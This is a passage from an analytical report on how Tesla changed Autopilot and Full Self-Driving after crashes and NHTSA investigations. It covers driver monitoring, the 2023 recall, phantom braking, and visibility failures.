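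Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, pointed out that texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every US state and that Tesla instructed drivers in its manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that allowing texting would invalidate earlier safety assessments, which had assumed that drivers were taking part in the driving. Her objection also applies to fleet data, because crash rates recorded while cars kept prompting drivers to look up cannot show what will happen once the prompts stop.

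Tesla's formal position in 2026 was still that its systems "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous", according to a statement quoted in Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. Its manual still held the driver responsible, but the software could prompt a driver it had detected as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". NHTSA told Tesla that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers conflicted with the company's manuals, and asked it to explain its contradictory public statements. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Musk promoted self-driving as a safer way for older people to get around, although the fine print still required the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement to watch the road.

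That September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had asked the US transportation secretary whether the cabin camera worked when a driver wore sunglasses or covered the lens. He cited an NBC News report that had found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). The videos cannot show how common this is among millions of cars. Popa quoted one owner who admitted sleeping at the wheel and explained, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

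### What prompted each change

The table covers changes to the software and two public promises to relax it.

| Date | Change or promise | Trigger | Evidence for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Shorter intervals at highway speed; lockout after three ignored warnings | Publicized crash; regulator's inquiry | Musk linked the update to Brown's death. The inquiry's role is inferred from timing. |
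| June 2018 | First warning after 15 to 30 seconds | Publicized crash | Inferred from timing. Tesla cited unspecified "data". |
| June 2018 | Message asks for light force | Customer convenience | Musk announced the new wording after owners complained. |
| Later in 2018 | Warnings easier to dismiss | Customer convenience | Inferred from timing, after the complaints that Electrek described. |
| Around January 2023 | Promise to drop wheel warnings for experienced FSD users | Customer convenience | Musk was agreeing to a user's request, as Bishop reported. |
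| December 2023 | Stricter checks and week-long suspensions | Regulator's inquiry | NHTSA raised its concerns in meetings with Tesla from October 2023. |
| By May 2024 | Altered sensitivity of the extra checks made just after a driver engages Autopilot | Unknown | NHTSA said it would examine the reasons. |
| November and December 2025 | Promise to allow texting, then a statement that FSD allowed it in some traffic | Customer convenience | Musk said it was what people wanted, though he also promised to check safety statistics. |

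Tesla may have relied on fleet data more than the table suggests, since it cited data in 2018 and safety statistics in 2025. But it gave no figures either time, so outsiders cannot tell what the data showed. There is also no direct evidence that competition prompted any of these changes, although Cadillac was using a camera to monitor drivers while Tesla still monitored them through the steering wheel. The time to fix cannot be measured yet. Tesla's developers were worried about inattentive drivers in 2015, and in 2026 a member of Congress was still asking whether the monitoring worked.

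## Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles and the 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA's inquiry into inattentive Autopilot drivers began as an investigation of Teslas hitting police cars, fire engines and other vehicles that had stopped to deal with earlier accidents. Tesla first sent out an update for that specific scenario, which enabled cars to detect flashing lights. In December 2023, after NHTSA had been investigating for more than two years, Tesla recalled two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, an attempt at a general fix. Both were over-the-air updates to the same system, so they can be compared fairly directly.

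### Eleven crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA counted eleven Tesla crashes at first-responder scenes in nine states, from one in Culver City, California, on January 22, 2018, to one in San Diego on July 10, 2021. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. On August 13, 2021, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 765,000 cars and gave its reasons in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021).

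Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by features such as flashing lights, flares, road cones and an illuminated arrow board. In all of them, the driver had been using Autopilot, or only its speed control, on the approach. Radar has difficulty telling a stopped fire engine, like a crossing trailer, from a sign or a bridge, but a fire engine is one of the easiest things for a person looking ahead to see on a highway at night. NHTSA therefore set out to study how Autopilot kept drivers engaged and where it would operate, as well as what it could detect.

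### The flashing-light update

In late September 2021, about six weeks after NHTSA opened the case, Tesla sent a software update to some of its models. When Autopilot was on in low light, the software would check for the flashing lights of emergency vehicles and, if it detected them, alert the driver and change the car's speed.

The patch suited the crashes on NHTSA's list. Flashing lights are distinctive and probably easier to recognize than every kind of vehicle that might be standing in a lane. But Tesla had not designed the patch for daylight, and it could not help with a broken-down car that had no lights on.

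NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla on October 12 to ask whether the company would file a recall for the update and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. The agency also asked which incidents had prompted the update, whether Tesla had run it in shadow mode, and how it would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

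A company must file a recall even if it fixes a defect with an over-the-air update, but it can dispute that there was a defect and say it merely added a useful feature. If every safety improvement counted as an admission of a defect, companies might release fewer of them.

But a recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners and report how many cars have received the remedy, and NHTSA can later open a recall query. An update sent without a recall is not subject to those checks. The flashing-light update does not appear in the chronology of the investigation that Tesla filed in December 2023, and NHTSA's main reports on the case include no estimate of how many crashes the update would have prevented.

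### What drivers did before impact

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 830,000 cars. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) dropped one of the original eleven crashes because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. It added six others, for a total of sixteen crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. One of the six happened in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, about four months after Tesla began sending out the patch. NHTSA did not say whether that car had received the patch, so the crash does not prove that the patch failed.

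Where NHTSA had video, it found that drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. The collision warning went off in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact. Emergency braking activated in about half.

In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though by Tesla's measure most had been paying attention. All eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel, and nine had given no warning about inattention until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine had given no warning at all since the driver last engaged Autopilot.

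All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads for which Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering function. Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic might have prevented the three truck crashes in Florida and Virginia, but it would not have prevented any of these sixteen.

NHTSA had also changed its view of responsibility. In 2017 it accepted Tesla's precautions against misuse as reasonable, but in 2022 it wrote that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. By then it had looked closely at a wider set of 191 crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because it could not reach a firm assessment. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had failed to step in when needed or had done so ineffectively.

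### The review of 956 crashes

The engineering analysis grew to cover 956 crashes reported through August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For the 446 that occurred between January 2018 and August 2022, NHTSA examined in-car video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, supported in some cases by video or logs.

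The agency excluded 489 crashes from its main findings. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of them, and 131 had too little information. In 81, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. The rest were 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD and 37 of other kinds. That left 467 relevant crashes, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides into three groups.

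The largest group was the 211 frontal collisions, in which a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. It included the emergency-scene crashes and all 13 of the fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. One of those deaths was at Warrenton. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y hit and seriously injured a child at highway speed as the child was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

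In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver, apparently unintentionally, switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel too hard. The speed control stayed on, so the car kept going while the driver still believed the software was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

The remaining 145 cars lost traction on wet or otherwise slippery roads. They usually left their lane almost immediately and often hit a roadside barrier.

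NHTSA's strongest evidence on attention came from the 109 frontal collisions in which it could measure how long the hazard had been visible:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 500 feet. NHTSA had data on how drivers responded in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent.

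Drivers who brake in time usually avoid the crash, so any sample of crashes will contain a high proportion of late reactions. The late-braking figures therefore do not show how often people using Autopilot stop watching the road. But the visibility figures make it hard to argue that most of these hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to respond.

### A cause beyond the reach of the patch

NHTSA found the same pattern in every Tesla model and every version of the hardware, which is evidence against a fault in a particular camera or radar. The agency blamed the mismatch between Tesla's weak driver monitoring and Autopilot's permissive design, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

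Teaching Autopilot to recognize one more kind of hazard leaves most of this gap open. Even if the flashing-light patch had existed from the start and worked perfectly, it could have prevented at most the sixteen known crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, or about one in nine of the 143 frontal collisions NHTSA studied in detail from roughly the same period. It would not have helped an inattentive driver when a truck crossed the road, or a driver who had cancelled the steering by accident. It might also have given some drivers another reason to trust Autopilot, though NHTSA presented no evidence of this.

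Driver inattention explains the crashes on slippery roads less well, because even an attentive driver may be unable to save a car once it begins to slide. NHTSA noted that Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions but did not prevent it. Weak control over how people used the system was the common cause of these crashes and the others, and inattention was only one result of it.

### The recall of December 2023

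NHTSA began presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla on October 16, 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on December 5 and filed it a week later. According to the recall report, the recall covered 2,031,220 cars built since October 2012 with any version of Autopilot's steering function up to that point. Tesla was installing the new software on the production line by December 7, less than eight weeks after the first meeting. Even if the company had started work earlier, writing the software probably took up only a small part of the nearly six years since the Culver City crash.

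NHTSA described the remedy as having five parts:

1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, turning the wheel too hard switched off the speed control as well as the steering, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver could tell that Autopilot was off.
2. Away from highways, the car applied stricter attention checks as it approached traffic lights and other traffic controls.
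3. It also monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

The first part was meant to prevent crashes like the 111 that followed an accidental override. But it was off by default in cars already on the road, and owners had to turn it on in a menu. They could also turn it off again, even while driving, as NHTSA's testers found. The second part made Autopilot stricter on roads with junctions but still allowed drivers to use it there, a weakness the NTSB had criticized since 2017. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the third part.

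Suspensions and larger warnings take effect only after the car detects inattention. In nine of the eleven emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, the car had given no warning before the final minute. Larger warnings would not have helped those drivers until then, and the drivers would have had little reason to fear a suspension. For such drivers, the remedy could work only if the new checks detected inattention that the old ones had missed.

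Tesla wrote in the recall report that it was issuing the recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and listed nine warranty claims that might be related. NHTSA had counted 467 relevant crashes, but wrote that its own analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Tesla's wording does not prove that its engineers disagreed with NHTSA, because a company facing lawsuits has legal reasons to concede no more than it must. But a company that rejects a regulator's analysis has little reason to do more than the regulator requires.

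### The recall query

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into the remedy the same day. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six followed a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three kinds of crash had continued. None of the 20 had a recorded injury.

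These crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall occurred over about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. The later rate is much lower, but the comparison is unreliable because the later count was preliminary and included only cars that already had the remedy, which Tesla was still sending out. Neither count is adjusted for how many miles people drove with Autopilot on.

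NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed for a proper comparison, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had calculated in advance how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on drivers. Tesla had until July 1, 2024, to reply.

The agency's early tests with the cabin camera covered found no change in when warnings began. This result was discouraging, but the tests did not show whether the remedy helped when the camera had a clear view.

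NHTSA also questioned two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, and the other dealt with high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and it asked why the company had left them out. Two and a half years earlier, Tesla had released the flashing-light update, another patch for a specific scenario, without filing a recall, and NHTSA had asked for its reasons then too.

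In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024), Koopman called the recall "the least possible remedy" and warned that other carmakers would copy it unless NHTSA responded forcefully. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, was more encouraged by the agency's response and said that "the feedback loop is working". Both judgments are reasonable. NHTSA had noticed within months that crashes were continuing and had demanded data, which it had not done after the 2016 update, but this did not by itself fix the remedy.

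### How long each step took

These are the intervals from the Culver City crash, rounded to the nearest month:

| Step | Date | Time since first listed crash |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA opens its investigation | August 13, 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| Tesla sends out the flashing-light patch | Late September 2021 | 3 years 8 months |
| Tesla files the recall | December 12, 2023 | 5 years 11 months |
| NHTSA opens the recall query | April 25, 2024 | 6 years 3 months |

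The patch had advantages over the general fix. It arrived more than two years earlier, and Tesla could have tested it by replaying recordings of the original crashes to see whether the software detected the lights. It also didn't require attentive drivers to do anything, whereas stricter monitoring affects everyone who uses Autopilot and had already drawn complaints in 2018. A company that measures its progress by the number of known failures it has fixed will tend to prefer such patches.

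A general fix is harder to check because its success depends on how people behave. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy over the air in 94 percent of the recalled cars by late July 2024, and the *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* of January 2026 puts the figure at almost 99 percent. Few workshop recalls could reach so many cars so quickly, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road. Cummings told Krisher that people can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If so, even a much stricter recall would have failed to prevent some of these crashes.

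The recall query was meant to determine how much the remedy helped. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) set out its scope, but the agency appears to have published no closing report by early December 2026, more than 31 months later, against a target of eight months. There is therefore still no confirmed date for a fix, almost nine years after the Culver City crash.

Outsiders can learn little from individual crashes. On April 14, 2025, a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing its 64-year-old driver. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) matched the death to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged. Because of the 30-second reporting window, the driver may have switched the system off, knowingly or not, before the car left the road. Tesla had the car's data but redacted its account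 of the crash.

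## False braking: a fault that software updates reduced

The best evidence that companies can learn from releasing driver-assistance systems comes from phantom braking, the name Tesla owners gave to their cars braking on open roads for obstacles that were not there. It frightened many owners but hurt very few. In the typical complaint, according to NHTSA's summary, a car using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override it. The main danger was that the car behind would not slow in time.

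### Missed hazards and false alarms

Braking software uses imperfect sensor readings to estimate whether something is in the way. In a simple design, it calculates a score and brakes if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real obstacles but causes more false alarms.

Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) measured this trade-off in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, using a test vehicle built from a golf cart. The vehicle's radar detects a possible obstacle, and its camera then checks that part of the image for edges, such as the outline of a person, because empty road has few edges. The researchers tried different thresholds on 317 images, 159 of which contained an obstacle.

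| Share of pixels that must be edges | Obstacles missed, of 159 | False alarms, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 80 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

(The first and last rows are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.)

The researchers chose 2.5 percent, and the cart braked in all 33 staged tests with a hazard, but also in all three tests in which the object stood outside its path. In the evening, street lamps and reflections added edges to the image, and only about a quarter of the camera's confirmed obstacles were real, compared with more than three quarters by day.

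Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, engineers need better sensors or better software. A fall in false braking is therefore a clear improvement only if the car does not miss more real hazards.

*Vision Zero* (2019) explains that emergency braking is so abrupt that carmakers tune it for very few false alarms and accept more missed obstacles. It argues that more false alarms are acceptable in a system that slows the car gently.

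### A test release withdrawn within a day

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of FSD to owners in its early-access test program. It had delayed the release by a day because the new software handled some left turns worse than the old, Carscoops reported. In the release notes, Tesla promised "reduced false slowdowns", according to Gizmodo. By Sunday morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quoted some of their descriptions, including "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

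Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) describes what happened next. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the collision warning and emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By the evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and found the cause. When a car woke from one of two standby modes, its two computer chips could stop communicating. The neural networks that processed video then ran unevenly and could assign a negative speed to a nearby vehicle, which set off the warnings and the brakes.

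Engineers wrote a correction that night and tested it until morning. Tesla began sending it out on Monday and turned the safety features back on in cars that had installed it. The company had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries. On Tuesday it decided to file a recall, two weeks after NHTSA asked why it had not filed one for the flashing-light update. When Tesla first filed its recall report on October 29, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected software. It later raised the total to 11,728 and said every car had the correction by November 12.

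Elon Musk defended the release by saying that, inside the company, "It is impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions," as quoted in Digital Trends' *Tesla pulls latest Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release*. The episode partly supports this argument for iterative deployment. A limited group of drivers found the fault overnight, and Tesla corrected it before anyone was known to have been hurt. But parked cars routinely wake from standby, and Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault within a day of hearing about it, so a test of waking from standby might have caught it before release. The emergency response also left some cars without automatic emergency braking until they received the correction.

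### Why complaints rose after radar was removed

A more persistent kind of false braking affected ordinary customers, mostly when using cruise control or Autopilot. NHTSA distinguished it from emergency braking, which comes with a warning. Complaints grew after Tesla dropped radar in May 2021.

Tesla had reason to expect less false braking without radar, because removing it should also have removed its false readings at bridges. Andrej Karpathy argued in a talk covered by InsideEVs that cameras were more precise. But cameras also make errors, and the cars no longer had a second type of sensor to check the cameras against. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman attributed false braking to a badly set decision threshold. He said that other companies check cameras against radar or lidar, a sensor that maps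 its surroundings with lasers.

Drivers' descriptions fit this explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) reports that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example as a truck approached in the opposite lane. Many complaints to NHTSA mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Ben Morris, who had owned three Teslas, told The Washington Post that false braking was very rare in his 2017 Model X, but that his family saw it every day in a 2021 Model Y. NHTSA later found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the change to cameras alone.

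Publicity also increased the number of complaints. The Post counted 107 in the three months before its February 2022 article, up from 34 in the preceding 22 months. In the two weeks after the article, NHTSA received about 250. Many of these owners must have been reporting slowdowns they had put up with for some time, because the cars cannot have become that much worse in two weeks.

### NHTSA's investigation, 2022 to 2026

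NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22-002, on February 16, 2022. The agency had received 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and it estimated that there were 416,000 of these cars. That month Tesla released an update aimed at unexpected slowing, and it released another in March. By May 4, when NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first list of questions, the agency had 758 complaints.

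NHTSA announced on July 2, 2026, that it had closed the case, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closing document, dated June 29, covers 695,000 cars. By then NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. The agency counted no crashes or injuries among them, though the Inquirer had mentioned at least one complaint that described an injury. NHTSA closed the case without a recall because the hazard to drivers appeared low and few people were still complaining. It added, as it had in 2017, that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

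Reuters compared about 300 complaints when the investigation opened with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. The first number is a running total and the others each cover a year or less, so monthly rates give a fairer comparison.

| Period | Complaints | Approximate number per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to January 2022 | 107 | 36 |
| February 16 to May 4, 2022 | 404 | 160 |
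| May 2022 to December 2023 | About 360 | 18 |
| 2024 | 45 | 4 |
| 2025 | 19 | 2 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

The first row is the Post's count, which covers a slightly different group of cars. The second and third rows are differences between NHTSA's totals, and they assume that its later yearly figures cover only complaints sent to the agency. These two rows are approximate, partly because NHTSA gave two figures for the total when its investigation opened, 354 in 2022 and 314 in 2026.

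### Whether the updates explain the fall

Complaints peaked just after Tesla sent out the first update. Publicity explains much of that peak, so it is a poor baseline for measuring improvement. But even compared with the three months before the Post's article, the monthly rate had fallen by about 95 percent by 2025, returning to roughly its level before the surge.

Fewer complaints do not necessarily mean fewer false slowdowns. The investigation covered only two model years, and by 2026 those cars were four or five years old. Some had probably left the road, and others may have been driven less. But most cars of that age are still in regular use, so this can explain only a small part of the fall in complaints.

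Changes in drivers' behavior could account for more. Some drivers stopped using the features that caused the trouble. Marlin Myers, a Model Y owner in Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had given up cruise control after about eight incidents in which his car slowed from around 70 mph to 40. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD and found that harsh false braking led some to stop using the system for a time. Other drivers may have learned to keep a foot near the accelerator.

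People also have little reason to report the same problem twice. One owner whose complaint appears in the AI Incident Database contacted Tesla and was told that the software was "evolving" and no fix was available. A driver who gets that answer may not complain again, even if the false braking continues. Complaints to NHTSA may therefore track the number of owners newly bothered by the problem better than the number of false slowdowns.

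NHTSA asked for data that could have settled much of this. In 2022 it requested the mileage each car had driven with the system on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked for figures on 2023 and 2024 models as a comparison. Owners of those newer cars had had less time to get used to the fault or give up on the system, so a low rate of false braking among them would be good evidence that the software had improved. NHTSA also requested the speed and force of braking in 148 video clips already classed as false slowdowns. Its closing document contains no rate per mile and no comparison with the newer models.

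The document also doesn't show whether Tesla reduced false alarms but missed more hazards as a result. Complaints would have fallen in much the same way if Tesla had simply raised the threshold for braking. NHTSA included missed emergency braking in its definition of the alleged defect in 2022 but dropped it in 2024, and its published conclusions cover only unwanted slowing.

Even so, Tesla's software probably did improve, though by how much is unknown. The decline in complaints lasted four years and was far too large for ageing cars to explain, and a remarkable number of owners would have had to give up on reporting the fault to account for the rest. Later versions may have contributed more than the two updates of early 2022, because NHTSA was still receiving about 18 complaints a month through the end of 2023.

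### Why this fault was easier to learn from

False braking happened so often that, in October 2021, fewer than 12,000 cars were enough to expose a new fault overnight. A test group of that size could drive for years without encountering a fault that causes one death in hundreds of millions of miles, and engineers would need even longer to tell whether a correction had worked.

False braking was also obvious to drivers. A driver feels the car brake and can see that the road is clear, whereas a driver who is gradually paying less attention may not notice. Engineers can also check the error afterwards, because the car then drives through the place where the obstacle was supposed to be. They can also search fleet data for cases where the driver pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking.

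Tesla also had a commercial reason to act. False braking put customers off features they had paid for, so fixing it would please the customers who complained. With driver monitoring, by contrast, customers had asked for fewer warnings, and Tesla sometimes obliged them.

Finally, the fault seldom hurt anyone, which gave Tesla time to try several corrections. Avoiding injuries depended partly on the drivers behind. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, nine of 32 drivers did not move their right foot when the car braked for no reason. On a busy highway, they would have relied on the driver behind to react. Michael Brooks, a safety advocate quoted in WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*, objected to Tesla testing its technology on the public and said that investigating each problem separately would not change that.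 The absence of recorded crashes does not answer his objection, because the people in the cars behind had not agreed to take part in a test.

Customers also report unnecessary braking far more often than missed hazards. Drivers notice nearly every false alarm, but an attentive driver who brakes for a real obstacle may never find out that the software had missed it. A company that relies on complaints may therefore set its thresholds for braking too high.

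## Full Self-Driving in glare and fog, and its traffic violations

Drivers may not realize that a car's cameras can no longer make out the road, though they do notice when it brakes for no reason. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which FSD kept driving through sun glare, fog or dust without warning the driver in time. It is separately investigating cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes under FSD's control. Both investigations appear to have still been open in early December 2026, although Tesla had changed its software in response to earlier problems of both kinds.

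### Cameras without radar

Radar sends out its own radio waves, which pass through fog and dust and are unaffected by sunlight, so it can still work when a camera lacks a clear view or usable light. Tesla gave up that backup when it began dropping radar in May 2021. It removed its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

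Elon Musk later explained the decision in messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Lambert replied that suitable radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek also reported that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

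Musk's argument is reasonable, but it matters most in clear weather. When two sensors disagree, the software must decide which to trust, and a poor second sensor can make the result worse. That is a greater risk when the cameras already provide good information. In thick fog they provide little, so adding radar can do less harm.

Tesla had prepared for such conditions. As it moved away from radar, it developed a "degradation detection system", software that checks whether the cameras' view has become too poor and alerts the driver. It sent this software to existing and new cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing report on the first stage of the investigation. Tesla therefore did not need to learn from customers that cameras can be blinded, but it could learn from release whether the new software would detect the problem early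 enough for a driver to take over.

Like automatic braking, that software must balance false alarms against missed hazards. NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert is less annoying but easier to miss. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers.

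The agency sent that letter on July 2, 2026. Reuters reported that the agency announced the end of its false-braking investigation the same day. The agency asked about every FSD update since April 2023 that had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether the car missed more real hazards as a result. Its published conclusions on false braking had not answered that question.

### Seven months between a death and a report

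On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash under the Standing General Order almost seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to FSD's degradation detection system the next day.

NHTSA gives these dates without explaining the delay. The Order's deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so a late report does not by itself prove a violation. But by October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*. It is unclear whether that problem delayed the report of the pedestrian's death.

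Tesla's engineers may not have known about the death for seven months, which would mean the company's data links failed when they were badly needed. Or they may have known and waited until the crash was reported to begin this correction. It may also be that other incidents prompted the update and the dates coincided by chance. The first two explanations are awkward for a company that presents its fleet as a fast way to learn, particularly since Tesla had found and corrected the false-braking fault of October 2021 within days.

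NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes and covers about 2.4 million cars. The agency received reports of all four crashes through the Standing General Order, which shows that mandatory reporting is useful even when the reports arrive late.

### An update that might have affected three crashes of nine

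By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the software meant to detect impaired visibility did not give the driver enough time to compensate.

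Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had been running it. A better warning may affect a crash without preventing it, because the driver still has to look up, understand what is wrong and brake. Tesla's estimate also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. The update may work better in milder conditions that never lead to a crash, but Tesla has published no evidence of this.

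NHTSA was not satisfied with the update either, and said in its notice opening the next stage that the available data raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Almost 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, the agency also did not know when Tesla had sent it out or which cars had it. Without those two facts, nobody outside the company can compare crashes before and after the update.

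Tesla described another remedy on an earnings call in April 2025, a "direct photon-counting" way of processing camera readings that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked which cars can use the method and whether it would have helped in each crash. Some of these crashes happened in fog or airborne dust, which can hide an obstacle from any camera even if the method eliminates glare.

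Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the investigation period, so the count of nine may be too low. If Tesla cannot reliably identify these crashes, it will have trouble knowing which examples to add to its training data, and even more trouble showing that an update made such crashes rarer. NHTSA did not say what the limitations were or whether Tesla had since overcome them.

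Tesla has fixed other camera problems to NHTSA's satisfaction. In April 2026 the agency closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, after updates that dealt partly with snow or condensation on the cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Snow on a lens is probably an easier problem than glare, because the software can look for it before the car moves. Glare can appear suddenly at highway speed, as the car rounds a bend or comes over a hill.

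### NHTSA's request for "Radar Saves Us"

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. It also began examining six more recent incidents. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that NHTSA has to reach this stage before it can pursue a recall. The first stage took 17 months, more than twice the agency's target of eight. If NHTSA meets its 18-month target for the second stage, it will finish in September 2027, nearly four years after the pedestrian's death.

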